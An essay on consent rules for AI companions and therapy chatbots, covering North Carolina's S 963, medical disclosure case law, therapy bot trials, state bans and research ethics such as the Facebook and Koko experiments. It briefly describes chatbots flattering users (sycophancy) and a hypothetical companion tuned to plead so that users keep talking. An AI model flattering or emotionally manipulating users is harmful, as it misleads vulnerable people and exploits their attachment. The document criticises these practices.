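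### The case against relying on notice

In *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, Frei and Sparzynski (2025) argue that notice is often insufficient for companions. They first point to the law itself, under which the duty to give notice may disappear where the AI is obvious, as it likely is to people who design their own companions on a platform such as Character.ai. The law may therefore not require a warning for the people at greatest emotional risk. Maya is in this position in Maine and California. The problem is now smaller in the EU, because the Commission narrowed the exception ten months after Frei and Sparzynski wrote.

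They also make a psychological argument that no redrafting would answer. Users of ELIZA, a simple 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, credited it with feelings even though they knew it was a program. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, recalls that the secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could use it in private. Modern companions imitate emotion far better. Frei and Sparzynski add that knowing they are talking to a machine can make people trust it and confide in it more, particularly if they are socially anxious. Maya already knows that Julian is software, and her attachment never depended on believing otherwise, so telling her may do little to change it.

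They also want companies to tell users that companions lack consciousness, can't feel emotions and can't return a user's empathy, contrary to what the advertising often suggests. They commend a 2025 North Carolina bill, S 624, because it would require such statements and the user's informed consent. They think these requirements would reduce the risk of harmful attachment.

But their psychological argument also counts against this remedy. If people grow attached to something they know is a machine, they may also grow attached to something they know can't love them. Frei and Sparzynski cite no evidence that a fuller statement, or a click beneath it, would prevent this. They also propose safeguards that don't rely on the user's understanding, such as limits on addictive features and a duty on companies to prevent harmful dependence. A better reason for the fuller statement is that Maya has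 a claim not to be misled about what Julian is, whatever she goes on to feel.

### Opt-in in North Carolina

The consent step that they praised is repeated almost word for word in Senate Bill 963, the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026). The bill isn't law. If enacted, it would take effect on 1 January 2027. Senator Jim Burgin filed it on 30 April 2026, and the Senate referred it to its rules committee on 4 May. As of early July, LegiPlex's *North Carolina Senate Bill S963* (2026) listed no later action. Burgin's earlier bill, S 624, went to the same committee in March 2025, and the UNC School of Government's legislative record lists no action on it since.

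The bill would reach much further than companions. It applies to anyone who provides a generative AI chatbot to users in the state and either has annual revenue above $100,000 or has more than 5,000 monthly users in the United States for at least half the year. Government chatbots are exempt, and so are purely educational or research services that don't make money from advertising or commercial use. Section 170-5 of the bill would require everyone else to tell users four things about the chatbot:

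- It is not human, human-like or sentient.
- It is a computer program that mimics human conversation by means of a statistical analysis of text that humans produced.
- It cannot experience emotions such as love or lust.
- It has no personal preferences or feelings.

The third statement is the one relevant to Maya. Under the notice laws, the company would have to tell her that Julian isn't human, which she knew when she subscribed. The bill would require it to say that Julian doesn't love her, which she may also know but has more reason to avoid thinking about. The bill still stops short of authorised deception, because the company wouldn't have to warn her that Julian will profess love anyway.

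Some of the wording is poor. Making the seller of a romantic companion declare that the product is not human-like is strange when the next statement says it mimics human conversation. The description of the technology is also incomplete, because developers often train chatbots further by rewarding the replies that people prefer, as the Congressional Research Service explains. A user who wonders why Julian is so agreeable would learn more from that fact than from a reference to statistics.

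The statements also leave out most of what could make Maya's consent informed. They describe what the chatbot is, but not what the company does with it or what might happen to her. She could read all four carefully and still not learn that some users become dependent, that the company is comparing two versions of Julian, or whether Julian's restaurant tips are advertisements. Figueroa argues that lawmakers should prohibit undisclosed promotion in such conversations because it passes off a sales pitch as part of an intimate exchange. The bill does contain a separate duty of loyalty to users, which might forbid some of these practices whether or not users agreed to them.

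The required information must be easy to find, clearly presented and shorter than 300 words. The word limit is one of the bill's better ideas, since people might read a page that short. The four statements take up fewer than fifty words in the bill, which would leave plenty of room to describe the risks.

Under the next clause, a user must give "explicit and informed consent to interact with the chatbot" through an affirmative action, such as clicking a button marked "I understand". That label is a mistake, because a person can understand what Julian is without agreeing to anything. A button marked "Start talking to Julian", next to an equally visible "No thanks", would record a decision.

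**Confirmed understanding.** The consent process must also "confirm the user's understanding of the chatbot's identity and limitations". The bill lists this after the click and joins the two with "and", which suggests that a click alone wouldn't be enough. A company could ask Maya whether Julian can miss her when the app is closed, and explain again if she answered yes. But if one press of "I understand" satisfied both requirements, the procedure would be little better than agreeing to terms. The bill requires the state's Department of Justice to write rules for carrying it out, and those rules could settle whether one click is enough.

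**No manipulative design.** Companies may not use deceptive design elements that manipulate or coerce people into consenting, or that obscure what the chatbot is. This rule would plainly cover a screen that hides the option to decline in pale grey type. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a picture of Julian looking hurt beside the words "No thanks". The picture puts emotional pressure on Maya, but a company could argue that it deceives nobody.

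The consent to interact must be separate from any privacy agreement and from other consents. The employee who types to a therapy chatbot about her marriage could then decide whether to talk to it without accepting a privacy policy in the same click. This clause does more than any other to separate the interactant's decision from the data donor's.

S 963 requires the information and the consent to be repeated at the start of each new interaction. The North Carolina General Assembly's earlier bill, *AI Chatbots* (2025), used the word "session" instead of "interaction", and neither bill defines its term. If Maya leaves a chat one evening and returns to it half an hour later, she is arguably still in the same session but may have begun a second interaction. If that counts as a new interaction, she would have to click through the consent screen twice that evening, and perhaps several hundred times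 in a year.

Under the North Carolina bill, Maya could only accept or refuse the whole conversation. She couldn't accept Julian and turn down the advertising, or agree to chat on condition that the app sent no messages when she was away. The bill would still improve on notice, because the conversation couldn't go ahead until she agreed to it. New York requires a notice but lets the conversation go ahead if she does nothing.

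This default would matter more for people who haven't chosen to talk to an AI. Simon, whose dead father's simulation kept writing to him, would plausibly get no messages from it until he clicked to begin. The bank caller could decline the voice agent, but the bill doesn't require the bank to give him a person instead, so he might have to accept the agent or leave his card uncancelled.

Anyone injured by a violation could sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and no contract could take that right away. Unlike S 624, S 963 would also apply the same consent process to companies that need a licence because their chatbots deal substantially with health information. Companies that didn't follow it could face a civil penalty of $50,000.

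### Objections to compulsory statements

Warnings lose force when people see them constantly. The Congressional Research Service calls this labelling fatigue, and also reports a concern that constant warnings could harm the mental health of vulnerable users. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider requiring reminders only during emotional or intimate conversations, instead of on a fixed timetable. Maya would then see none while she and Julian discussed a film, but would get one as she described her loneliness. A reminder at that moment would be more relevant but could also be crueller, and the company would have to monitor her conversations for intimacy to time it. Frei and Sparzynski also suggest that a companion should answer truthfully whenever a user asks what it is. This avoids both drawbacks but helps only users who ask.

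There are also constitutional objections in the United States, where the right to free speech includes a right not to speak. The California Senate Judiciary Committee set out the relevant tests when it analysed SB 243. Courts presume that a law that regulates speech by its content is unconstitutional, and uphold it only if it is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling purpose. They are more lenient when a law makes a business say something in a commercial setting, and generally uphold it if it directly advances a substantial government interest.

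The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the committee that several parts of the bill would fail. One was the required statement that companions may not be suitable for some minors. The group considered it overbroad because it assumes that all companions pose risks to minors. The legislature kept the statement. In the passages the committee quoted, the group didn't object to the notice that a companion isn't human.

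That notice looks fairly safe under the lenient test, since it is true and protects people from an obvious deception. The four statements in S 963 are more vulnerable, because philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could be sentient and a company would have to present one side of the dispute as fact. If the state defended the statements as a way to prevent dependence, it would also need evidence that they work, and Frei and Sparzynski don't supply any.

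North Carolina would probably find it easier to defend a requirement that companies describe their own conduct. The company knows whether someone has paid for Julian's restaurant tips and whether it is testing which version of Julian keeps Maya up latest, and Maya can't find out unless the company tells her.

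## Therapy bots and the medical model of consent

Therapy bots are conversational AI systems offered or used for mental health support. Medical consent rules seem more likely to fit them than to fit other chatbots, because a person might otherwise take the same problem to a clinician. For decades, medical practitioners have had to tell patients facts about their treatments, and courts have worked out in some detail how much they should disclose.

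### How much a clinician must tell

Under the professional standard of disclosure, a doctor must tell a patient what other responsible doctors would tell her. A patient who sues under this standard usually needs another doctor to testify that responsible doctors would have disclosed the missing information. Under the reasonable-patient standard, the doctor must tell her what a reasonable person in her position would want to know before deciding.

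A federal appeals court in Washington made the reasonable-patient standard prominent in 1972, when it decided *Canterbury v. Spence*. Jerry Canterbury was nineteen when William Spence operated on his back. Spence hadn't mentioned a risk of paralysis that he later put at about 1 percent, because he thought the warning might deter patients from surgery they needed. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed about a day after the operation, and within hours he couldn't move his legs. The court held that a doctor must disclose any risk that a reasonable patient would probably consider significant, and can't withhold it merely because the patient might then refuse treatment. American states remain split between the two standards.

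The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and her obstetrician didn't tell her about a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. They did get stuck, and her son has cerebral palsy. The court said doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and any reasonable alternatives, such as a caesarean in Montgomery's case. It also said doctors must consider what matters to the particular patient, and that reciting technical information and asking for a signature isn't enough.

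The choice of standard would matter a great deal for chatbots. Under a professional standard, a company could leave the important facts in its terms of service if its competitors all did the same. Under a reasonable-patient standard, it would have to disclose what a reasonable user would want to know. An employee telling her firm's chatbot about her marriage, for example, would want to know whether the firm can read what she writes.

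Pillay (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians*, compared the codes of four American professional associations, for counsellors, psychologists, doctors and social workers. The codes require clinicians to discuss goals, techniques, risks, benefits and alternatives, and they treat consent as ongoing. If a client who came about insomnia starts describing an assault, for example, she and her therapist need to agree again on what they are doing. When a treatment lacks established techniques, the psychologists' code also requires psychologists to tell clients that it is still developing, what its risks are, what alternatives exist and that they are free to decline. A psychologist who offered clients a generative therapy bot today would have trouble arguing that this rule didn't apply.

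### What a therapy bot would have to disclose

A user first needs to know what the bot is for and what method it follows. Sobowale and Humphrey (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, tested the four most popular therapy bots in OpenAI's GPT Store in June 2024 by playing two fictional patients with depression. On scales from 0 to 1, all four bots scored at least 0.75 for building rapport and keeping boundaries. All four scored zero for therapeutic approach, which covered whether a bot identified the kind of therapy it offered and kept to it. They also scored zero for openness about training data. Newer models converse better, but that doesn't make their developers publish more. Users also need to know how reliably the bot applies its method. According to research described by Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*,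 chatbots show remarkable empathy but are inconsistent in adapting cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) techniques to the user.

The known harms are easier to list than to quantify. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review published that August, in which Alexander Diel, John Torous and colleagues examined 119 papers and catalogued 22 types of harm from chatbots. They concluded that the frequency of false statements, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was unclear, as was the effect on users. A chatbot provider therefore can't give users a reliable percentage risk for these harms, as Spence could have given Canterbury.

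Confidentiality is the protection users are most likely to wrongly assume they have. Martinez-Martin and Kreitmair (2018), in *Ethical Issues for Direct-to-Consumer Digital Psychotherapy Apps*, found that services without professional therapists have no duty to keep what users say confidential, and generally admit this in their terms. One such service, 7 Cups of Tea, reserved the right to share chats with third parties of its choosing. Larrauri and colleagues note that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, doesn't cover many digital mental health platforms. They worry that employers or insurers could use the data to identify people with costly conditions, a risk that may be greater when the employer pays for the chatbot.

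A disclosure would also have to state whether any human will notice a crisis, what alternatives the person has, and who is responsible if the bot does harm. Patients can hold a therapist to a professional code, but many companies deny in their terms that they provide therapy. American states often require therapists to act when a client threatens someone. Rodgers (2026) points out in *Paging Dr. Chatbot* that chatbots have no equivalent duty.

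### What the trials found

VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) calls Therabot, built at Dartmouth College, the first generative mental health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial. Michael Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Xi's *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (2026) reports that symptoms fell further in the Therabot group. Among participants with depression, scores on a standard questionnaire dropped by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group.

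That is a large difference, but two features of the trial limit what a company could promise based on it. Research staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed at risk or the bot replied inappropriately, a safeguard most commercial products don't offer. And people on a waiting list know they aren't being treated, which tends to make any treatment look better.

The pooled evidence is more modest. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials with 1,301 participants, not including the Therabot trial. At the end of treatment, chatbot users' depressive symptoms were 0.40 standard deviations less severe than those of the comparison groups (95 percent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62). If scores follow a bell curve, the average user did better than about 65 percent of the comparison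 group. The effect on anxiety was close to zero.

Eight of the ten trials used bots that select from prepared replies, so the average is weak evidence about generative ones. The treatments lasted between one and sixteen weeks, and only four trials followed people up afterwards, for three months at most. The comparison was a book or e-book in five trials, a waiting list in three and usual care in two. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, observe that company employees with a financial stake ran several of the early, favourable studies.

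Reports from November 2026 are even less encouraging. In *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, Yesil (2026) reports that a review of generative bots found a modest benefit for depression, but the trials were too weak to show whether the technology itself caused it. In *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, Yesil (2026) reports that giving new and expectant mothers a generative chatbot didn't reduce their anxiety or depression over a year. A fair disclosure could therefore claim a small to moderate short-term benefit for depression in some groups, but not that a bot works as well as a therapist.

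### A sample disclosure

Suppose the employee's firm buys a fictional therapy bot called Lantern. She could read the middle column of this table before her first conversation. The right-hand column is for the company and its regulator.

| Item | What she would read | Is there evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lantern offers exercises for stress and low mood. It can't diagnose you. Nobody has assessed whether it suits you. | Yes, the company knows this |
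| Method | Software writes every reply. It tries to follow cognitive behavioural therapy, but it may fit the exercises to your situation badly. | Missing: how often this happens |
| Benefit | In short trials, people using similar bots had somewhat fewer symptoms of depression than people given a book, usual care or a place on a waiting list. The trials found no clear effect on anxiety. | Missing: a trial of Lantern itself, and any lasting effect |
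| Harms | Lantern may tell you false things, agree with you when it shouldn't, or become hard to stop using. We don't know how often. | Missing: the rates |
| Crisis | No person reads your messages as you send them, and Lantern may miss signs that you are in danger. Call or text 988 if you might hurt yourself. | Missing: how often it misses them |
| Confidentiality | A therapist's duty of confidentiality doesn't cover this chat. We store messages for 90 days, and a court could make us hand them over. Your employer sees only how many people use Lantern. | Yes, the company knows this |
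| Alternatives | Your benefits include six sessions with a human counsellor, with a wait of about seven weeks. You could also see your doctor, try a self-help book or do nothing for now. | Yes, the employer knows this |
| Responsibility | No licensed clinician is responsible for your care. Our head of clinical safety, Ana Ortiz, answers complaints within two days. | Yes, the company knows this |

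The text is a little over 200 words long, well under the 300 that North Carolina's bill would allow. Half of the items concern facts that the company or the employer already has, so neither has an excuse for leaving them out. Nobody knows the answers to the other half, and the psychologists' rule on treatments that are still being developed suggests that users should hear this too.

Such a page would probably frighten off a few people whom the bot could help, and a company might object to it for that reason. But Spence gave the same reason for not disclosing the risk of paralysis, and the court rejected it.

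### Therapeutic misconception

Even a good consent form may fail to correct what people already believe. In 1982 Paul Appelbaum and colleagues used the term "therapeutic misconception" for a mistake they had noticed among psychiatric patients in research. The patients assumed that researchers had chosen their treatments to benefit them individually, when the study's design determined the treatments. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023) argue in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* that users of therapy bots make a similar mistake when they expect the care that a clinician would give.

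The example is an invented patient, Jane, who has lost her job and can no longer afford weekly sessions. Her therapist suggests a $10-a-month chatbot that will monitor her mood, offer CBT exercises and alert the therapist to serious changes. Jane improves, and tells the bot things she never told her therapist. Some months later, a new job makes her anxious and depressed, and she tells the bot she is having suicidal thoughts. It gives her exercises, reading material and helpline numbers, and notifies the therapist, who calls her. Jane is disappointed that the bot couldn't do more.

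Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon blame marketing for part of this misconception. The makers of Woebot, a CBT chatbot, stated on its website that it shouldn't replace clinical care, but they also promoted it there as an answer to waiting lists and to care that is unavailable when people need it. Other companies advertised that therapists or university researchers had helped build their apps. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon borrow the term "efficacy overflow" for this tactic, in which evidence that CBT works when therapists deliver it makes an app that uses CBT look proven too.

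They also blame the simulated bond. Psychologists commonly divide the alliance between therapist and client into agreed goals, agreed tasks and an emotional bond. A user can agree on goals and tasks with a chatbot, but they argue that the bond exists only on the user's side. Woebot told people it was proud of them, and some users in one study described it as "a real person that showed concern", even though it reminded them that it wasn't one. Participants in the Therabot trial rated their alliance with the bot about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.

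Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon conclude that the more deceptive this bond is, the better it works, which would mean that honesty reduces the benefit to users. But Woebot's users bonded with it despite the reminders, so any reduction may be very small. For the same reason, a disclosure page probably won't prevent the misconception on its own.

Jane, however, overestimated how well the bot would work, which some bioethicists call therapeutic misestimation. This isn't quite the mistake Appelbaum described, because she knew what the bot was for and it did what her therapist had said it would do. Better evidence about the bot's benefits would help prevent such overestimates. The closer parallel to Appelbaum's patients is a user who assumes that the bot's replies are meant only to help her, when the company also chooses among versions of the bot by how long people keep talking. If Lantern's maker does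 this, the sample disclosure needs a sentence saying so.

### Terms of service and the "wellness" label

Most apps rely on their terms instead of anything like this page. Accepting those terms falls short of clinical consent, partly because few people read them. Martinez-Martin and Kreitmair also point out that users may assume a therapist's obligations apply because the product is presented as a kind of therapy, and the disclaimer is in the part of the terms they skip. Larrauri and colleagues add that the patients who most need support are the least likely to read or understand such a document. Martinez-Martin and Kreitmair suggest interactive screens that slow people down, short lists of the main risks, and video or audio explanations.

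A surgical consent form tells the patient about risks, and the surgeon remains answerable for careless work. A therapy app's terms are typically meant to limit what the company is answerable for, so users give up protection by accepting them, often without learning anything. Presenting the terms more clearly wouldn't change that purpose.

In the United States, many of these products can avoid medical regulation because they count as "wellness" products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease, but a low-risk product for general wellbeing can fall outside that regulation. A maker that says its bot "helps you manage stress" is making a wellness claim, while one that says its bot "treats depression" is making a medical claim, though the bot might hold the same conversation in either case. Larrauri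 and colleagues report that in January 2026 the FDA issued guidance suggesting it would consider putting more AI applications in the wellness category.

The label affects what a company can disclose, because companies that don't have to prove a benefit to a regulator have little reason to pay for the trials that would fill the gaps in Lantern's table. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon describe the resulting apps as advertised for their therapeutic techniques but labeled non-therapeutic.

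### Bans, disclosure laws and professional guidance

Some American states now regulate AI therapy directly instead of relying on how a product is labeled. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can be fined up to $10,000.

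The Act defines consent more carefully than almost any other law on chatbots. Consent must be explicit, informed, specific and revocable, and accepting broad terms of use that mention AI among other things doesn't count. But this definition applies only when a licensed professional wants to use AI for notes or similar tasks in a recorded or transcribed session. The Act gives people no way to consent to talking to a therapy bot. It bars licensed professionals from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions, so Jane's arrangement would be illegal in Illinois even though her therapist proposed and supervised it.

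The Act exempts publicly available self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. A company that calls its bot a wellness coach can argue that the bot is exempt. The law thus gives companies another reason to use the disclaimers that confuse people, while prohibiting therapy bots that a clinician monitors.

Rhode Island copied the structure of the Illinois law in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version the same month (Moen 2026, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*). Nevada prohibits companies from suggesting that an AI is a therapist or offering one programmed to provide professional mental health care, with fines of up to $15,000. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder 2026) lists these four states along with Colorado, Maine and Tennessee, though Moen describes Tennessee's law as a single sentence about advertising. California's legislature passed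 SB 903, which would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy (Ibarra 2026, *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice*), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (The Professions Cloud 2026, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*).

Utah allows therapy bots and regulates how companies run them. Under the Utah Code's *Disclosure requirements* (2025), the supplier must make clear that the bot is an AI before a user can access it, again after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. The Utah Code (2025) also forbids suppliers to use what users type to choose or tailor advertisements. Moen adds that suppliers can't sell users' health information or messages, and that a supplier gains a legal defence if it files a safety policy. These rules don't require suppliers to get users' permission before starting a conversation, but they remove some of the risks that users would otherwise have to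 read about and accept. This may protect a tired user better than a longer disclosure would.

Professional guidance mostly addresses clinicians. Pillay proposes that they tell clients whenever AI is part of treatment, explain its limits and costs, let clients opt out, and offer a human alternative where feasible. Utah's Office of AI Policy has a 54-page letter of best practices for therapists, according to the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. In a November 2025 advisory, the American Psychological Association also warned the public not to use chatbots or wellness apps as a substitute for a qualified professional.

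Clients seem to want much the same. Bates, Antor and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Trust AI*, surveyed 14 students with recent experience of counselling. The students expected counsellors to ask for informed consent before using AI, and they wanted human judgement in a crisis. All of them had seen a human counsellor, so the survey doesn't cover people who turn to a bot because they can't see one.

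### Consent without a clinician

All of these clinical rules assume a clinician who has assessed the patient and owes him competent care whatever he signs. She can refuse to provide a treatment that would be wrong for him, ask him to explain the plan in his own words, and correct any misunderstanding. A company that copies the consent form without providing such a clinician gives users only part of this protection.

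Checking understanding is the easiest of these to replace. Software could do it by asking a question or two like those North Carolina's bill might require, perhaps more reliably than a hurried doctor. But software can't take responsibility for her care, and the company has a financial interest in finding her suitable.

Defenders of therapy bots reply that the comparison with a clinician is irrelevant to people who can't see one. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in the United States in 2025, and a 2022 survey in which 60 percent of therapists weren't taking new patients. They followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. One couldn't afford $200 for therapy or an online service's reduced rate. Many knew about the risks to their privacy and independence but kept using the chatbots because the alternatives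 were worse. For people in this position, the right comparison is a trial of the bot against a waiting list, since they would otherwise be waiting.

The shortage of care is a good argument against the Illinois ban, which removes the bot without shortening the wait, but a weak one against disclosure. Doctors still tell patients about a drug's side effects when it is the only one available, and the Lantern page takes about a minute to read. If the user is in immediate danger, the company should show her the crisis line first and leave the rest until later, much as doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent.

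It is harder to decide whether a shortage of clinicians excuses companies from a clinician's duties. Health services often respond to shortages by letting nurses do work that doctors used to do, and the nurses still owe duties to their patients. But meeting such duties costs money. Woebot's maker shut the app down in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed this largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. If strict rules drive out products built for mental health, people will use general-purpose chatbots, whose makers promise less and have tested less. All 18 people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed already used general-purpose chatbots, although the study was also open to users of mental health products. A reasonable compromise would require any company that sells a product for people in distress to name a clinician responsible for its safety, without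 requiring a clinician for each user.

That compromise wouldn't reach most of those 18 people, who had never signed up for anything resembling therapy. They began with emails or coursework and drifted into talking about their lives. One said, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening" until a conversation upset her. A sign-up page couldn't have asked them to consent to emotional support that neither they nor the company expected. The psychotherapist's practice of asking for consent again as therapy proceeds suits them better. When a conversation that began with a spreadsheet turns to panic attacks, the chatbot could say that it isn't a therapist and that no duty of confidentiality applies, mention other sources of help, and ask whether the person wants to go on.

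## Deployment as an experiment and the research model of consent

Research ethics requires more openness than medical treatment does, because a researcher asks people to take a risk so that others can learn something, while a doctor recommends treatment for the patient's own benefit. The rules of research ethics matter for chatbots because companies learn by trying things out on their users. If the company behind Julian, Maya's companion, gives half its subscribers a version that pleads a little when they say goodnight, Maya may be in a trial she has never heard of.

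### The Belmont principles

In 1974 the US Congress created a commission to work out the ethics of research on people. The commission's *Belmont Report*, published in 1979, sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those less able to do so. Beneficence means avoiding harm and trying to do good. Justice means sharing the burdens of research fairly. Researchers in the Tuskegee study violated this last principle when they withheld effective syphilis treatment from poor Black men to observe how the disease progressed.

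The commission called an activity practice if its only aim was to help a particular patient and it had a reasonable chance of working. It called an activity research if it was designed to test a hypothesis and produce general knowledge. It wanted any activity with an element of research to be reviewed. The test of the pleading Julian isn't practice, because the company wants to know what keeps subscribers talking, whether or not that helps Maya.

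The commission also thought research calls for fuller disclosure than medicine. A volunteer may want to know considerably more about the risks than a patient would, because the patient needs the treatment and the volunteer could avoid the risks. The commission suggested asking what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know.

Some studies would fail if their participants were fully informed. The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information if the study truly requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is a plan to tell participants afterwards where appropriate. Researchers must still answer direct questions truthfully. The report also warns them not to confuse disclosure that would ruin a study with disclosure that would only inconvenience them.

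The Belmont Report declines, in a footnote, to make policy on social experiments and leaves that to a successor body. Applying the report to a chatbot company therefore means extending it by analogy.

### What the Common Rule requires

The Common Rule, a regulation shared by many US federal agencies, turns these principles into procedure. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), researchers must tell people that they are being asked to join a study, what it is for, how long it lasts and what will happen to them. They must describe the foreseeable risks, the expected benefits, any better alternatives and how far the records will stay confidential. They must also say whom to contact, and that people can refuse or leave at any time without losing anything they are otherwise entitled to.

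Where appropriate, researchers must also tell participants that a treatment may carry risks nobody can yet foresee, and promise to share new findings that might change their minds about continuing. The consent form must open with the facts most likely to help a person decide whether to take part. Researchers can't use it to ask participants to give up legal rights or release anyone from liability for negligence, which many terms of service try to do.

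An ethics board can grant a waiver of consent, which lets researchers study people without asking them, if all of these conditions hold:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable private information, they couldn't practicably do the study without it in that form.
- The waiver won't adversely affect people's rights and welfare.
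- Whenever appropriate, people receive further relevant information afterwards.

HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines "minimal risk" as expected harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Daily life is an awkward standard for AI companions because, if millions of people already talk to one every night, a company could argue that any risk it poses has become ordinary.

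The same regulation allows a form of authorised deception. It exempts certain brief, harmless experiments on consenting adults from most of its requirements. If the researchers plan to deceive participants, the exemption applies only if each person agrees beforehand, knowing that the researchers will conceal or misstate what the study is about. A researcher could use this exemption to compare two chatbot personalities without revealing the difference, but she would have to tell participants beforehand that she was hiding something.

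### Whom the rules bind

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, so it usually doesn't apply to a company that spends its own money testing its own product. The rule also defines research as work designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and a firm can say that its test doesn't qualify because it only wanted to know which version of Julian sells better.

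This second way out of the Common Rule is narrower than it looks. The rule counts manipulating someone's environment for research purposes as an intervention, and the pleading Julian seems to qualify. If the company's scientists publish a paper on attachment from the results, they would find it hard to deny that they were seeking generalizable knowledge. But the rule still wouldn't apply unless the research were federally funded or regulated.

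The FDA, however, has its own consent rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, and these bind private companies, though a therapy bot sold as a "wellness" product may not be covered. Maryland also extends the federal protections to research on people in the state, whoever funds it. Many universities review all their research on people, whatever its funding, so a professor may need permission for a study that a company could run without it.

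### Consent to real-world testing in the EU

European law comes closer to giving test subjects an opt-in. Article 61 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires a provider that tests certain AI systems in real-world conditions to get each subject's freely given informed consent beforehand. The provider must explain the test's aims, conditions, duration and possible inconvenience. Subjects can refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. The provider must also explain how they can ask it to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them, and give them a dated copy of their consent.

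The original text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* also protects subjects in ways that don't depend on their judgement. An authority has to approve the testing plan, though in many countries the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. A test can last six months and be extended once for six more. Police can skip consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, as long as the test has no negative effect on the subjects and the police delete the subjects' data. An accompanying recital treats consent to testing as separate from consent to data processing, which matches the difference between an interactant and a data donor.

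Article 60 originally covered only the high-risk systems listed in the Act, such as software that screens job applicants. Amendments in July 2026 extended real-world testing beyond that list, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's general exemption for research before a product reaches the market doesn't cover real-world tests.

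But the scheme covers only systems that aren't yet on the market. A job applicant who helps to test an unreleased screening tool gets an explanation, a right to leave and a copy of her consent. Maya probably gets none of these when the company tries out a new temperament on her, because Julian has been on sale for years.

### Facebook's news feed

The best-known dispute about company experiments is over a Facebook study. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people, leaving out some posts with positive words for one group and some with negative words for another. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic co-authors published the results in 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative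 words.

The paper stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy. Forbes reported that the policy didn't mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University's ethics board had decided that it didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal later acknowledged in an expression of concern that Facebook didn't have to follow the Common Rule, but noted that people may not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out.

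A board might have granted a waiver of consent, since the risk was plausibly minimal for most users. Facebook always chose which posts to show, and the average effect was tiny. But an average over hundreds of thousands of people is little evidence of how the experiment affected the few who were severely depressed that week, so a board might also have asked Facebook to monitor for harm.

It is less clear that Facebook needed the waiver. Telling people that it was hiding their friends' happy posts would have spoiled the result, but the company could have asked for volunteers for unspecified experiments on their feeds, to be explained afterwards. The sample would have been less representative, which is a real drawback, and a board might reasonably have granted the waiver on those grounds for so mild an intervention. Facebook had no good reason not to tell people afterwards. It could have sent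 each of them a message within days, but they learned about the experiment from the news two years later.

### Koko's support messages

In January 2023, Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko, the peer-support service he co-founded, had used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to provide mental health support to about 4,000 people. People on Koko write about a problem, and other users write back. In the test, those helpers could have GPT-3 draft a reply and then edit or discard it. Morris reported that people rated the AI-assisted messages higher than those written by humans alone, and that response times fell by half. He also wrote that once people learned a machine had helped, "it didn't work", because simulated empathy felt empty.

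Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived 4,000 people in distress. Morris replied that nobody had been paired with GPT-3 without knowing it, that the feature was opt-in, and that messages were labeled as written in collaboration with Koko Bot. If he was right, Koko didn't hide its use of AI in the way some of the coverage suggested.

Morris's reply applies better to the helpers than to the people they were helping. Helpers chose whether to use GPT-3. The people waiting for an answer were only notified of its use. Morris told NBC News that anyone who didn't want such a message could skip it without reading it, but skipping it meant going without the help they had asked for.

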